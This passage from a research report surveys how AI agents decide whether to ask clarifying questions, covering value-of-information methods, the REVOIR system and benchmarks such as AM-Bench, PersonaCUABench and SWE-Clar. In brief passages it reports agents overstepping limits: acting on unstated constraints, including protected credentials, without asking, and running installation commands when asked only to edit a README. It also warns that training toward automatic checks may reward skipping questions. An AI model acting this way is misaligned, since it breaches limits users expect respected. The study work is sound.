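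The program starts with a probability distribution over utility functions, which the researchers estimated from those of women in an earlier study. It then repeats these steps:

1. Find the best strategy given the current distribution.
2. Estimate how much the woman would lose, on average, by following that strategy instead of the one that is really best for her. If the loss is below a set threshold, stop and recommend the strategy.
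3. Otherwise, ask the question with the highest value of information.
4. Use the answer to update the distribution.

Each question is whether the principal prefers an outcome to a gamble that gives the best outcome with probability *p* and the worst otherwise. Her answer shows whether her utility for that outcome is above *p*.

The umbrella example shows how the program picks *p*. Suppose the assistant knows that the walker minds getting wet, but not how much of a nuisance the umbrella is, so a walk with it is equally likely to have any utility from 0 to 1. If the probability of rain is 0.3, leaving the umbrella behind has an expected utility of 0.7, and packing it has an expected utility of 0.5.

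| Question about a walk with the umbrella | Expected utility after asking | Value of the question |
|---|---|---|
| Is it worth more than 0.5? | 0.725 | 0.025 |
| Is it worth more than 0.7? | 0.745 | 0.045 |
| Is it worth more than 0.9? | 0.725 | 0.025 |

The second question is best because 0.7 is the point at which the assistant's best strategy changes. Chajewska and colleagues prove that if the utilities of different outcomes are independent, the best *p* is always one at which two strategies tie, so the program only has to compare a short list of questions.

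The average loss in step 2 equals the value of a perfect answer, and no question can be worth more than that. If the threshold is no higher than the penalty for asking a question, the program never stops while a question is still worth asking. It may ask too many, though, because it doesn't subtract any penalty from a question's value. Chajewska and colleagues suggest subtracting one, since some questions are harder to answer than others.

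They tested the program on utility functions recorded from 51 women, with 108 possible outcomes. With the looser of two thresholds, it asked an average of 2.3 to 3.9 questions, depending on the mother's age, and the average loss was between 0.01 and 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. With the stricter threshold, it asked 5.9 to 9.0 questions, and the average loss was at most 0.015. Real interviews would probably go less smoothly, because people get tired and contradict themselves.

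The same approach works with other decision rules. In *Incremental Utility Elicitation with the Minimax Regret Decision Criterion*, Wang and Boutilier choose questions that reduce the largest possible regret.

### Why the most informative question can be the wrong one

Many newer methods choose the question that most reduces the agent's uncertainty. They measure uncertainty by entropy. If the agent gives each hypothesis θ a credence of b(θ), the entropy in bits is

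H(b) = −Σ b(θ) × log₂ b(θ)

The information gain of a question is the entropy now minus the entropy the agent expects after hearing the answer. In the umbrella example, asking whether the walk is worth more than 0.5 gains 1 bit, because the two answers are equally likely. Asking whether it is worth more than 0.7 gains only 0.88 bits, but its answer is worth nearly twice as much.

Information gain can also favour a question that has nothing to do with the decision. Suppose the principal in cake or death has one of eight favourite colours, all equally likely, and the colour has no bearing on the choice. Asking for her favourite colour gains 3 bits, while asking "cake or death?" gains only 1. An agent that maximised information gain would ask about the colour first, even though that question is worth 0 and "cake or death?" is worth 0.5. *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems*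 gives another example, where learning how much someone would like an outcome is useless because the outcome can't happen.

Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, show that information gain is the special case of the value of information in which asking carries no penalty and the agent's only reward is the logarithm of the credence it gives to the true hypothesis. Such an agent benefits from becoming more certain, even if its later actions don't improve.

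Information gain is a reasonable substitute if all the hypotheses call for different acts and the stakes are similar. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) uses it to discourage models from asking safe, generic questions, by scoring a question well only if the answer shifts the model's credence towards the user's real goal.

*CONTRA* (2026) describes a method for programming tasks that looks for questions whose answers would change how the program behaves. An older method, which asked questions when several draft programs behaved differently, asked many unnecessary ones. Models that decided for themselves whether to ask often missed necessary questions. With each of four models, CONTRA had the best balance between asking necessary questions and avoiding unnecessary ones.

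### How REVOIR decides whether to ask

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues built a system called REVOIR that estimates the value of a question before asking it. It treats a conversation as an assistance game in which only the user knows what she intends. Suppose she asks who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*. She might mean the 1947 film, with Edmund Gwenn, or the 1994 remake, with Richard Attenborough. REVOIR would work through these steps:

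1. A language model lists several things she might mean and rates from 0 to 10 how well each fits the conversation. REVOIR scales the ratings to add up to 1 and uses them as credences.
2. The model drafts an answer and scores it from 0 to 1 against each possible meaning. The average of these scores, weighted by the credences, is the value of answering now, less any cost to the user of reading the answer.
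3. The model also drafts several questions. For each one, it simulates the reply she would give under each meaning, revises the credences and drafts the answer it would give next. The average score of those later answers is the value of asking, less the cost of reading the question and writing a reply.
4. REVOIR asks the best question if that is worth more than answering now.

REVOIR scores each later answer with the credences it would have by then. This avoids the mistake of the naive agent in the "cake or death" problem, which judged its later actions by its present values.

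The calculation changes if the user can correct a wrong answer. Let *s* be the expected score of the first answer, *w* the credence in the likeliest meaning, *s′* the expected score after a correction, and *c* the cost of making one. REVOIR estimates the value of answering now as

s + (1 − w) × (s′ − c)

Suppose the two films are equally likely, a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0. Asking lowers the score by 0.1, and so does a correction. If the first answer is final, answering now has an expected score of 0.5 and asking has a score of 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, so REVOIR asks. If the user can correct the answer, answering now has an expected score of 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.95, so REVOIR names one of the actors and waits. Answering first then scores higher than asking because it takes up the user's time only when the answer is wrong, while a question always does.

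This reasoning assumes that a wrong first attempt does no harm. In the cake or death problem, an agent that causes three deaths can't undo them after learning that its principal wanted a cake.

REVOIR also needs a common scale for the things the user might mean, so it scores every answer from 0 to 1. In cake or death, one cake and three deaths would then count equally, as they do under range normalisation. REVOIR would therefore undervalue a question if a mistake would be much more serious under one meaning than another. In one test, the researchers penalised messages by word count. The penalty was zero up to a limit, then rose steadily to 1 at twice the limit. With a limit of 100 words, the penalty for a 200-word message would cancel out the whole benefit of a perfect answer.

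### Testing REVOIR on ambiguous questions

For the first test, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues used questions with several possible meanings. One language model played the user and replied according to one of those meanings, and a judge model scored the final answer from 0 to 1. These are the results for a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, when its first answer was final:

| Method | Questions per conversation | Score |
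|---|---|---|
| Answers at once | 0 | 0.495 |
| Reasons before each step (ReAct) | 3.8 | 0.541 |
| REVOIR, strictest word limits | 1.9 | 0.537 |
| REVOIR, best-scoring limits | 5.6 | 0.553 |
| Information gain, best-scoring limits | 5.3 | 0.540 |
| Picks the best of 20 attempts at each step | 5.6 | 0.564 |
| Knows the right answer and rephrases it | 0 | 0.619 |

The highest-scoring method generated or read more than three times as much text as REVOIR. The differences in score were small, partly because even a model that knew the right answer scored only 0.619. REVOIR's clearest advantage was that it needed few questions. At the strictest limits, it nearly matched ReAct while asking half as many questions.

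REVOIR asked fewer questions when the user could correct its answer. At the loosest word limits, its average fell from 5.6 questions to 2.6, plus 1.3 corrections. The version that maximised information gain went from 9.1 questions to 8.5, plus 1.7 corrections. It kept asking because its objective was to reduce uncertainty, even though a correction would have been enough.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also tested whether longer reasoning helps models decide when to ask. They ran GPT-5.4-mini at five levels of reasoning effort. Above the "low" setting, it asked very few questions, and its answers didn't improve consistently. Other reasoning models behaved similarly. The researchers suspect that the models used the extra reasoning to work on their answers rather than to consider whether a question would help.

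When asked about *Miracle on 34th Street*, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite listed the actors from four versions instead of asking which one the user meant. When it reasoned before answering, its direct answers scored higher than any of the methods that asked questions. The scoring didn't penalise long answers, so the model lost no points by hedging. Listing four actors is often a sensible way to answer, but an agent can't book four different flights and let the user pick one afterwards.

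### Testing REVOIR on household tasks

In the second test, an agent had to make breakfast in a simulated kitchen for a user with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk or drinks before food. Its score was the percentage of those preferences it satisfied. The table separates new users from those whose profiles the researchers had used for training or as examples.

| Agent | Familiar users | New users | Questions |
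|---|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 27.5% | 28.6% | 0 |
| Reasons before each step (ReAct) | 36.1% | 36.8% | About 2 |
| Trained to ask useful questions | 44.1% | 42.9% | About 10 |
| Always asks | 52.1% | 50.8% | About 22 |
| REVOIR without example profiles | 51.5% | 49.5% | About 2 |
| REVOIR with example profiles | 58.8% | 56.0% | About 2 |
| Knows all the preferences | 65.5% | 65.5% | 0 |

REVOIR satisfied more preferences than the agent trained for the task while asking about a fifth as many questions. It also beat the agent that always asked, but only when it had user profiles as examples. For familiar users, those examples included the user's own profile, so 56% is the fairer result.

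Much of the improvement came from how REVOIR represented its uncertainty. The version in the table gives a separate credence to each preference, such as "avoids dairy". Another version used the same rule for deciding when to ask, but gave credences to complete sets of preferences. Without examples, it satisfied only 33% to 36%, no better than ReAct, so estimating the value of a question doesn't help much if the hypotheses are poor.

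REVOIR may also have stopped asking too early. The penalty for each question was only 0.0005, or a twentieth of a percentage point, while the agent that knew all the preferences satisfied at least 6.7 percentage points more of them than REVOIR did. REVOIR evaluates one question at a time, so it can miss questions that are useful only in combination, such as those put to the two unreliable informants in cake or death.

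No real users took part in either test. Nine people judged conversations from the first test, and they agreed with the simulated user in 72 of 89 cases about whether the final answer was satisfactory. But they rejected only 8 of the 18 answers that the simulated user rejected. Real users might therefore make fewer corrections and miss some that they ought to make. REVOIR still did well when the simulated user declined to answer a fifth of its questions, with replies such as "Just go with your best guess."

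### Unclear requests and unstated values

The two tests involve different kinds of uncertainty. In the *Miracle on 34th Street* example, the agent doesn't know what a sentence means, and the answer "the 1947 film" settles that only for the current conversation. In the kitchen, the agent doesn't know what the user cares about, and the answer "I avoid dairy" is useful at every later breakfast. The mathematics of asking is the same in both cases, but the need to ask is often easier to notice when a request is unclear. A clear request can still leave out something that matters a great deal to the user.

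For *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote several versions of 48 computer tasks. Some versions left out the goal, some left out context such as which data to use, and others left out constraints on what the agent was allowed to do. They ran the tasks with five models in four harnesses, which are the programs that connect a model to its tools.

| What the request leaves out | Agent finishes the task | Agent respects the constraints | Agent does both | Estimated gain from its questions |
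|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – |
| The goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 24.1 points |
| Context | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 9.6 points |
| Constraints | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 3.2 points |

Nobody replied to the agents' questions, so Huang and colleagues estimated the last column by assuming that an agent that asked would have done as well as it did with the complete request. The gain of 3.2 points implies that agents asked in only about one run in twenty when the constraints were missing. They could finish the task without asking, so nothing prompted them to stop.

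An agent can't be expected to guess every rule its principal forgets to mention. But some of these constraints concerned protected information such as login credentials, and a careful human assistant might well ask before using those. The constraints are also closer than the goals to what this report calls values, because they describe what the principal would object to as well as what she asked for.

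*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) found a similar gap in tasks that involve running software systems. Agents asked more often when it was less clear which system to change. But when researchers made the purpose of the request vaguer, one agent's rate of asking rose from 30% to 63% and then fell to 50% for the vaguest requests.

### Asking often and asking well

Some models ask much more often than others. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), three models each worked through 100 sessions of office tasks with missing information, and had a tool for asking the user. GPT-5.2 asked at least once in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, the two models that asked had already taken almost half of their actions when they did so.

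How often a model asks also depends on its harness. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8% of runs in the Codex harness and 10.5% in another, probably because Codex gives the model an explicit tool for asking, according to the paper. DeepSeek-v4 asked in only 1.7% of runs. In AM-Bench, agents asked questions in 26.6% of runs with incomplete requests in one harness, compared with about 10% in the other three. A low rate of asking therefore doesn't always mean that a model failed to detect that information was missing.

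An agent that asks often may still not ask useful questions. In *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a language model played 44 different people and asked agents, in each person's own words, to carry out tasks on the web. The agents completed 44% of the requirements on average, compared with 69% when they received the original instructions. Across all the models and tasks, the agents asked 609 questions, only 24% of which were about something the user had left out.

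Better questions would have solved only part of the problem. In 60% of the cases where an agent lost points, it had acted on what the user said but still made a mistake. Neither requiring GPT-6 Astra to ask a question nor showing it the user's profile closed the gap.

Another 11% of these cases weren't really failures. In one, an agent had to hire a freelancer for a user who wanted to confirm a fixed price before any offer went out. The agent stopped before sending the offer, and the user rated it five out of five, but the automatic check counted the task as failed because there was no offer. Training agents to pass checks like this may teach them not to stop and ask.

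Developers can also train agents to ask. In one test, the agent in *CLEAT* (2026) asked for clarification on 85.6% of vague instructions. Across vague and clear instructions together, it correctly decided whether to ask in 84% of cases. Other methods asked about vague instructions at similar rates, but their overall accuracy varied widely because some also asked about clear instructions.

Agents that ask useful questions also seem to do better work. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) based 100 programming tasks on real jobs from the freelance site Upwork that had each paid at least $4,000. Agents had to question a simulated client before writing any code. One copy of each agent then wrote the software, while a separate copy answered questions about what the client wanted.

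GPT-6 Astra did best, with 87.5% on the questions and working software for 67 of the 100 jobs. Across nine models, the two scores correlated at 0.89. Some of that correlation probably reflects general ability, since a better model is likely to be better at both. Understanding a client also isn't enough, since GPT-6 Astra still failed a third of the jobs.

All these agents were told to clarify the requirements first, so the study doesn't measure whether they would have asked on their own. In the real conversations behind the tasks, clients revealed an average of 69% of the missing requirements in the first quarter of the conversation.

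### Agents with real users

The best evidence about real users comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which analysed about 500,000 sessions with Claude Code, its own programming agent. Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. According to a blog summary of the study by the software company Cosmic, Claude asked in 16.4% of turns on the most complex tasks, while users interrupted it in 7.1%.

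| Common reasons why Claude Code stopped | Share |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather test results or other diagnostic information | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To request missing passwords or access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

Only 13% of the stops were to clarify an unclear request. Choices between approaches may depend on what the user values, such as whether she prefers a quick repair or a thorough one, but they may also be purely technical. Claude itself sorted the stops into these categories. Anthropic warns that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments. The company says it trains Claude to ask when a task is ambiguous, and it encourages other developers to do the same with their models.

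Asking a question wouldn't prevent every mistake. *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real programming sessions, includes one in which a user asked an agent to update a README file, which explains how to use a piece of software. The agent started running installation commands instead. The user interrupted and repeated the request word for word, since it had been clear the first time.

Experienced users rely more on corrections. Anthropic found that people new to Claude Code let it act without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, and that this rose to over 40% among the most experienced. Interruptions rose over the same period, from about 5% to 9% of turns. REVOIR's reasoning implies that an agent can ask less when someone is ready to correct it and its mistakes are easy to undo. In a separate sample of actions by agents built on Anthropic's models, only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible.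 But a user can correct only the mistakes she notices, so an agent has more reason to ask before changing something she is unlikely to check.
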